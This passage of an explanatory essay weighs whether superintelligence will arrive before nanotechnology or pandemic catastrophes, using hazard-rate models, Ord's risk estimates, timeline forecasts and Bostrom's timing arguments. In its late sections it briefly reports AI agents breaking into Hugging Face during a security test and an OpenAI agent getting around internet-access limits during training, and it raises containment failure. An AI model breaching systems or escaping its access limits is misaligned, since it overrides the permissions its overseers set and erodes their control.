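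The dispute then turned to whether an AI could calculate exactly how molecules behave, in which case it would hardly need a laboratory. The time an ordinary computer needs for an exact quantum calculation generally grows exponentially with the size of the system, so researchers use approximations. Nvidia made a similar trade-off in electronics when it cut one calculation from three hours to three seconds with an AI system that was 94% accurate. A fast approximation is very useful for trying out ideas, but an engineer would still want the slow calculation before paying for a factory run.

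Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that an AI wouldn't have to simulate everything. It could choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict, and learn from the huge number of published experiments. It could also leave a margin for error. If its estimate of the energy needed to break a bond might be off by 5%, the AI could design its machine to apply 10% more than the estimate.

The Ottawa experiments show where a margin like that would fail. When the tool pulls away, the bond between the carbon and the tool has to break while the bond between the carbon and the chip holds. A simplified calculation put the first bond at 5.200 electronvolts and the second at 5.139, so the bond that needed to break was about 1% stronger. Pulling harder would not help, because extra force strains both bonds. Yet the researchers found by experiment that the right bond nearly always broke. A cleverer designer might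 have picked a pair of bonds with a larger difference, or run a better calculation, but it would still have had reason to check the result.

A superintelligence would therefore probably still need experiments, but fewer of them. In the earlier model, development takes *n* rounds of trial and error, each lasting time *t*. If human researchers need 1,500 rounds of a week each, they will take about 29 years. An AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only 150 rounds would take about three years, and if it could also cut each round to a day, it would take about five months. Better thinking mostly reduces *n*, while reducing *t* requires faster equipment, which an AI without robots would have to persuade people to build.

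Nobody knows how large these savings would be. In a debate under the 2023 review, one participant and the physicist who wrote the review both gave estimates they described as guesses. The participant gave about a 50% chance that a million superintelligences could develop some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. The physicist doubted that even a million of them could do it in a year, because they couldn't build enough laboratories in time.

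If the sceptics are right, nanotechnology will take longer to develop even after superintelligence arrives. People would then have more time to notice what the superintelligence is doing, provided it can't hurt them by other means.

### If they advance together

Perhaps neither technology has to come first, and early versions of each help develop the other. One participant in the LessWrong debates predicted that machine intelligence and nanotechnology would "spiral in together". Better AI would design better molecular machines, which would make better computers, which would run better AI.

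The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, discussed this possibility in a post from about 2009. According to the post, Drexler expected in *Engines of Creation* that automated design systems would make very complex nanomachines possible, whether or not those systems had human-level intelligence. The post's author said engineers already relied on such software but had stopped calling it AI, and guessed that "real" AI was about ten years away and real nanotechnology would come ten years after that.

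Joint development would make it harder to say which came first, because both technologies would arrive in stages. A laboratory might have machines that assemble simple parts years before it has a nanofactory, while its AI is superhuman in chemistry but not in most other fields. Kruel objected that one must still come first, and he is right if we choose an exact threshold for each. But if the technologies reach those thresholds only a few months apart, the order may depend more on where we set them than on anything researchers do.

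But the two technologies don't help each other equally. AI keeps improving on ordinary chips without atomic precision, whereas nanotechnology has progressed slowly without AI and could gain a great deal from it. The participant who predicted the spiral also expected machine intelligence to come slightly earlier, because an artificial brain needs only many copies of one basic molecular component, a logic switch, while a self-sufficient nanofactory would need many different parts that work together.

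The first uses of nanotechnology may also favour AI. Cowie and colleagues hope to apply their methods to molecular electronics and quantum devices, not self-copying machines. The strategy researcher likewise guessed that nanotechnology would lead to more powerful computers before new weapons. If so, a sudden advance in mechanosynthesis could bring superintelligence closer before it produced the feared weapons, making it more likely that superintelligence comes first.

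## Which arrives first, and can the order be chosen?

The earlier examples were about the probability of another catastrophe before a fixed date for superintelligence. But the timing of both events is uncertain, and a forecaster can allow for this by giving each event its own hazard rate.

### The chance that another catastrophe comes first

Let *a* be the yearly chance of superintelligence and *b* the yearly chance of some other catastrophe, given that neither has happened yet. Suppose that both rates stay constant and that neither event affects the other. In any short period, the two chances are in the ratio *a* to *b*. So whenever the first event happens, the chance that it is the catastrophe is

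P(catastrophe first) = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from each major danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses his estimates to compare AI with the other risks. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, or about 0.034% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the chance that such a pandemic comes first is 1.7%. If superintelligence has a 10% chance each year, that chance falls to 0.3%.

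AI that falls short of superintelligence could make pandemics easier to cause. If it raises *b* to 1% a year, the pandemic has a 33% chance of coming first in the slower case and a 9% chance in the faster one.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | If superintelligence has a 2% yearly chance | If superintelligence has a 10% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034% (Ord's figure for engineered pandemics) | 1.7% | 0.3% |
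| 1% (an invented figure, with help from AI) | 33% | 9% |

The 1% figure is very high for an existential catastrophe. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first biology survey gave only 1.5% for an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, assuming AI could match top virologists. A rate of 1% is more believable for a terrible pandemic that humanity survives. On these numbers, superintelligence is very likely to come before an existential pandemic, but a lesser pandemic has a good chance of coming first.

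### What constant rates leave out

The chance of superintelligence arriving changes from year to year, because researchers have to make a series of advances first. Suppose that nobody can build it for the next ten years, and that it then has a 10% chance each year. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance every year, its chance of coming first rises from 9% without the delay to about 18%. More than half of that 18% comes from the first ten years, when superintelligence can't yet be built.

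The two rates probably also move together, since progress in AI can raise both. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If it advances quickly, superintelligence has a 10% yearly chance and the pandemic 1%. If it advances slowly, the rates are 2% and 0.034%. Overall, the pandemic has about a 5% chance of coming first. If we swap the pandemic rates, so that the higher one goes with slow AI progress, the chance is about 17%. The average rates haven't changed, but the higher pandemic risk now lasts longer because superintelligence tends to arrive later.

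Averaging Ord's figure over the whole century may also understate the yearly risk before superintelligence, because he may have expected superintelligence to reduce the danger later in the century. If the entire 1 in 30 fell within fifty years, the yearly rate would be about 0.07%, and the chance of the pandemic coming first in the slower case would be 3.3% instead of 1.7%.

If the rates are constant, one event or the other is certain to happen eventually, but people usually care about a shorter period. At annual rates of 2% for superintelligence and 1% for the catastrophe, there is about a 20% chance that the catastrophe comes first within thirty years, a 40% chance that superintelligence does, and a 40% chance that neither happens in that time. A catastrophe that destroyed chip factories without ending civilization could also postpone superintelligence by decades.

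### Estimates of the danger

Estimates of total existential risk have been high for a long time. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. As Thorstad recounts, participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and Ord later put the chance of existential catastrophe by the same date at 1 in 6. All three estimates include the risk from AI, so we can't infer from them how likely another danger is to arrive first.

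Ord's estimates for individual risks are more useful. He gave AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers 1 in 30 each, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural dangers together 1 in 10,000. Engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers add up to about an 8% chance if we treat them as independent. If superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the formula gives about a 4% chance that a catastrophe from one of these three comes first.

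These estimates are one careful person's judgments, made before current language models existed. Another existential catastrophe would probably come first only if the estimates were many times too low.

### Estimates of when superintelligence will arrive

Most surveys about advanced AI ask about something less than superintelligence. A survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which McAleese summarizes, asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts asked when AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the 2023 result and notes that estimates have fallen quickly in recent years. The forecasting website Metaculus asks about the first general AI system.

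The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) strictly, as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
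| Metaculus, 2022 | General AI | 2041 |
| Survey of 2,778 experts, 2023 | AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |

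The institute's experts give only about an 80% chance that most of their panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date of 2050 therefore implies roughly a 40% chance by that year, or about 2% a year at a constant rate. The latest Metaculus date implies about 11% a year. The 2% and 10% rates used above are therefore close to current forecasts for AGI, though not for superintelligence. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

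The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pays more attention to trends in what AI can do. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, AI that can complete sixteen-hour tasks would be able to complete a year's work, or about 2,000 hours, in two to three years, after seven more doublings. If each doubling took seven months, it would take about four years. But this doesn't give a date for superintelligence, because the trend could change, and a system that can finish a year-long software project may still be worse than people at many other things.

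Of the forecasts in the table, only Müller and Bostrom's survey includes an estimate for superintelligence. The experts gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. The length of this gap matters a lot for the order. If it lasted five years and AI raised the risk of a catastrophe to 1% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of a catastrophe during the gap.

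All these dates deserve some suspicion. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that people consistently make big mistakes when thinking about AGI timelines, and listed fourteen.

### Why Bostrom wanted superintelligence first

If the order is still open, people may be able to influence it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise governments on policy. It would also speed up nanotechnology research, shortening the period in which somebody could build destructive self-copying machines but nobody had defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed one exception, that nanotechnology would help people copy human brains into computers, which some might think a safer way to reach superintelligence.

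Superintelligence has dangers of its own, but Bostrom thought humanity would have to face them whatever the order. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending civilization. Nanotechnology has a 10% chance if people face it alone, but only a 1% chance if a superintelligence helps them. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 72% (0.9 × 0.8) if nanotechnology comes first and about 79% (0.8 × 0.99) if superintelligence does.

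The advantage of superintelligence coming first can disappear if people have to rush to build it. If rushing raises the risk from superintelligence to 30%, the chance of surviving both technologies is 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%, and humanity would be safer if nanotechnology came first. In this example, rushing helps only if it adds less than about seven percentage points to the risk from superintelligence.

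The argument also depends heavily on the claim that people can't avoid superintelligence. If they could avoid it forever, then, ignoring other dangers, they would face only the 10% risk from nanotechnology and have a 90% chance of survival.

### When haste lowers the total risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk occurs once, during a transition such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence exposes people to state risks for longer but gives safety researchers more time to reduce the step risk.

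McAleese tried to estimate which effect is larger. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural dangers together add only about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese called his estimates very uncertain, but delay would still reduce the total risk if that ratio were a hundred times too high.

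Other dangerous technologies strengthen the case for building superintelligence quickly. They also carry step risks, and Ord's figures imply a total of about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% is less than 0.1% a year, so delaying superintelligence would still be worthwhile on McAleese's numbers. But the technologies may arrive close together. If the whole 8% fell within one decade, the risk would be almost 0.9% a year, and another year's delay would add nearly as much risk as it removed. Hurrying therefore makes the most sense for someone who expects several dangerous technologies soon and thinks superintelligence could protect people from them.

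However, comparing percentage points slightly understates the value of delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a more exact rule: people should wait as long as the yearly proportional gain in their chance of surviving superintelligence is larger than the yearly chance of extinction from everything else. If a year of delay raises their chance of survival from 50% to 51%, that is a 2% gain, so they should wait if the other risks add up to less than about 2% a year. Going from 90% to 91% is a gain of only 1.1%. Delay is therefore more valuable when AI is more dangerous, as long as safety research keeps making progress.

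The model also gives a level of risk at which people should stop waiting. Suppose the risk from superintelligence shrinks at a proportional rate *s* each year, and the background risk is *b*. Then

acceptable risk = *b* / (*b* + *s*)

If the AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait to build superintelligence until the AI risk is about 1%. If the AI risk starts at McAleese's 50%, that would take a little under forty years. If the background risk were 1% a year, they should wait only until the AI risk is about 9%, which would take about seventeen years.

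Different actors may put different values on *b*. A government that fears nuclear attack cares about its own survival as well as humanity's, so it may accept a 9% risk from superintelligence when it would be best for humanity to wait until the risk falls to 1%. Sharing safety research can then backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 15% to 8%, this government would build superintelligence, although humanity would be better off if it waited.

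The background risk is also uncertain. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that the 0.1% annual figure associated with the economist Nicholas Stern may be at least ten times too high. A background risk of 0.01% a year would reduce the acceptable AI risk to about 0.1% and add more than twenty years to the wait.

### What is best for people alive today?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours building superintelligence sooner because he asks what would be best for people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might cure both. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

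In his simplest model, people have forty years left on average, or 1,400 years if superintelligence keeps their death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If it added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In his later models, which account for safety research, a short wait is often best. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for perhaps a few months or years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants the pause to be fairly short, partly because almost-general AI could make the world more dangerous in the meantime, for instance by helping people make bioweapons or provoking a major war.

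These models can't settle which order minimizes existential risk. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had left that question for future work, which "might never get done". Ageing doesn't threaten civilization, but it eventually kills everyone, so including it makes haste look much better. Replacing the 0.1% background risk in the earlier formula with an annual death rate of 2.5% raises the acceptable AI risk from 1% to 20%. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's position accelerationist and said he found it abhorrent in present circumstances.

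A pause before release also protects people only if the system is harmless while researchers test it. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A much more capable system might not stay contained during the pause.

### Slowing the other dangers instead

People can also change the order by delaying technologies that pose other existential risks. In 2002 Bostrom called this kind of policy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible.

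Slowing the catastrophe is better than rushing superintelligence. Suppose again that superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving each year and the catastrophe has a 1% chance. By the first formula, the catastrophe has a 33% chance of coming first. Doubling the rate for superintelligence cuts this to 20%, and so does halving the rate for the catastrophe. But if superintelligence arrives sooner, researchers have less time to make it safe, whereas slowing the catastrophe doesn't reduce the time they have. McAleese makes the same comparison and doubts that it is wise to rush superintelligence just to put it first.

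The obvious difficulty is getting everyone to cooperate. Bostrom thought that no ban on a technology could prevent every violation, and that with self-copying machines a single violation might be fatal. Much biological knowledge is also dual use. But a policy that only has to change the order doesn't have to work forever. If superintelligence is twenty years away, delaying a dangerous technology by twenty-five years may be enough. People sometimes stop voluntarily, as scientists did with mirror bacteria, at least when there is little money in continuing.

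If the leading AI companies hold back while chips keep improving, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence later, including some with no safety staff. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build one. McAleese calls this side effect of slowing AI a hardware overhang, and slowing biology has no equivalent. He suggests slowing progress in chips as well, so that only a few large, easily watched companies can build a superintelligence.

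### Would superintelligence end the danger?

The case for putting superintelligence first assumes that it would make the other dangers much smaller. McAleese thinks this follows from the definition, because an aligned superintelligence would not itself be a danger and would be powerful enough to remove all the others. But superintelligence is defined only as being much better than people at thinking. Some dangers might have no good solution, and the people in charge might not adopt the solutions a superintelligence recommended.

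Suppose that, in the nanotechnology example, help from a superintelligence reduces the risk from 10% to 8% instead of to 1%. Putting superintelligence first then raises the chance of surviving both from 72% to just under 74%. Rushing to build superintelligence first would be worthwhile only if it added less than two percentage points to the risk from superintelligence.

The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, describes it as important among people concerned with existential risk. Thorstad doubts it and asks what would make the risk fall so far. To the suggestion that humanity will become wiser and more united, he replies that if a country with 5% of the world's population started to care equally about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, which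 is too small a change to explain such a fall.

Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that people will spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from new technology more than from consumption, and that safety research can create risks too. A system for pushing asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also push them towards it.

Thorstad explicitly leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, because it raises questions he thought too difficult for one paper. His criticism therefore does not refute Bostrom. Someone who thinks existential risk is high, and agrees with Thorstad that neither wisdom nor wealth would lower it, has more reason to hope that superintelligence could.

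Still, in his models, the value of superintelligence depends heavily on how far it would reduce the risk. If humanity faces a constant 20% risk every century, it will survive about four more centuries on average. At 1% the average is about 99 centuries, and at 0.1% it is nearly a thousand. A superintelligence that got humanity through one dangerous decade but left the risk at 20% a century would be worth far less than one that nearly eliminated the risk.

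Readers of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* disputed his starting point. One argued that a high risk that never falls is at least as strange as one that soon falls, because people who face a serious illness or an attack usually either die or return to safety. Another replied that existential risk depends mostly on technology, which may not follow that pattern. The analogies to illness and attack don't offer much evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

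Danger may also continue because rival states could still go to war if each had a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI that starts out aligned may not stay that way if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

### Could people decide not to build it?

Bostrom was most doubtful about bans on technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, so it should be easier to restrict.

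Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If the first superintelligence needs 100,000 chips and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, one chip would be enough after ten and a half years. But under a strict ban, fewer people would be improving the algorithms, and superintelligence may require a minimum amount of computing power however good the algorithms are.

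AI companies slowed down several times in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which ended on 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped further work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

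Some of the people running these companies wanted a wider slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. President Trump, by contrast, promised never to "stifle" AI.

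These events refute the strongest version of unavoidability, which holds that competition makes any delay impossible. Companies gave up time and probably money while their rivals kept working. But the completed pauses lasted only weeks, and companies began them to fix particular problems before continuing. In February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

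Permanent restraint would be much harder, because everyone able to build a superintelligence would have to hold back every year. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence. If 72 groups could each build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 1% chance of breaking a ban in a given year, the chance of at least one violation that year would be slightly above 50%. At present far fewer groups could succeed, and inspectors would make violations less likely. Rendall and colleagues also see little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, which makes an agreement more plausible than talk of a race suggests.

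Yudkowsky and Soares propose an open-ended treaty banning superintelligence, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. So far, people have shown only that they can postpone superintelligence for a short time. Nothing that happened in 2026 proves that they couldn't do so for decades.

A long delay would also leave more time for other catastrophes to happen. The chance of an existential pandemic during a ten-year pause would be about 0.3% at Ord's rate, and almost 10% if the risk were 1% a year. McAleese therefore recommends reducing the other risks too, which would make it safer to delay superintelligence if alignment researchers needed more time.
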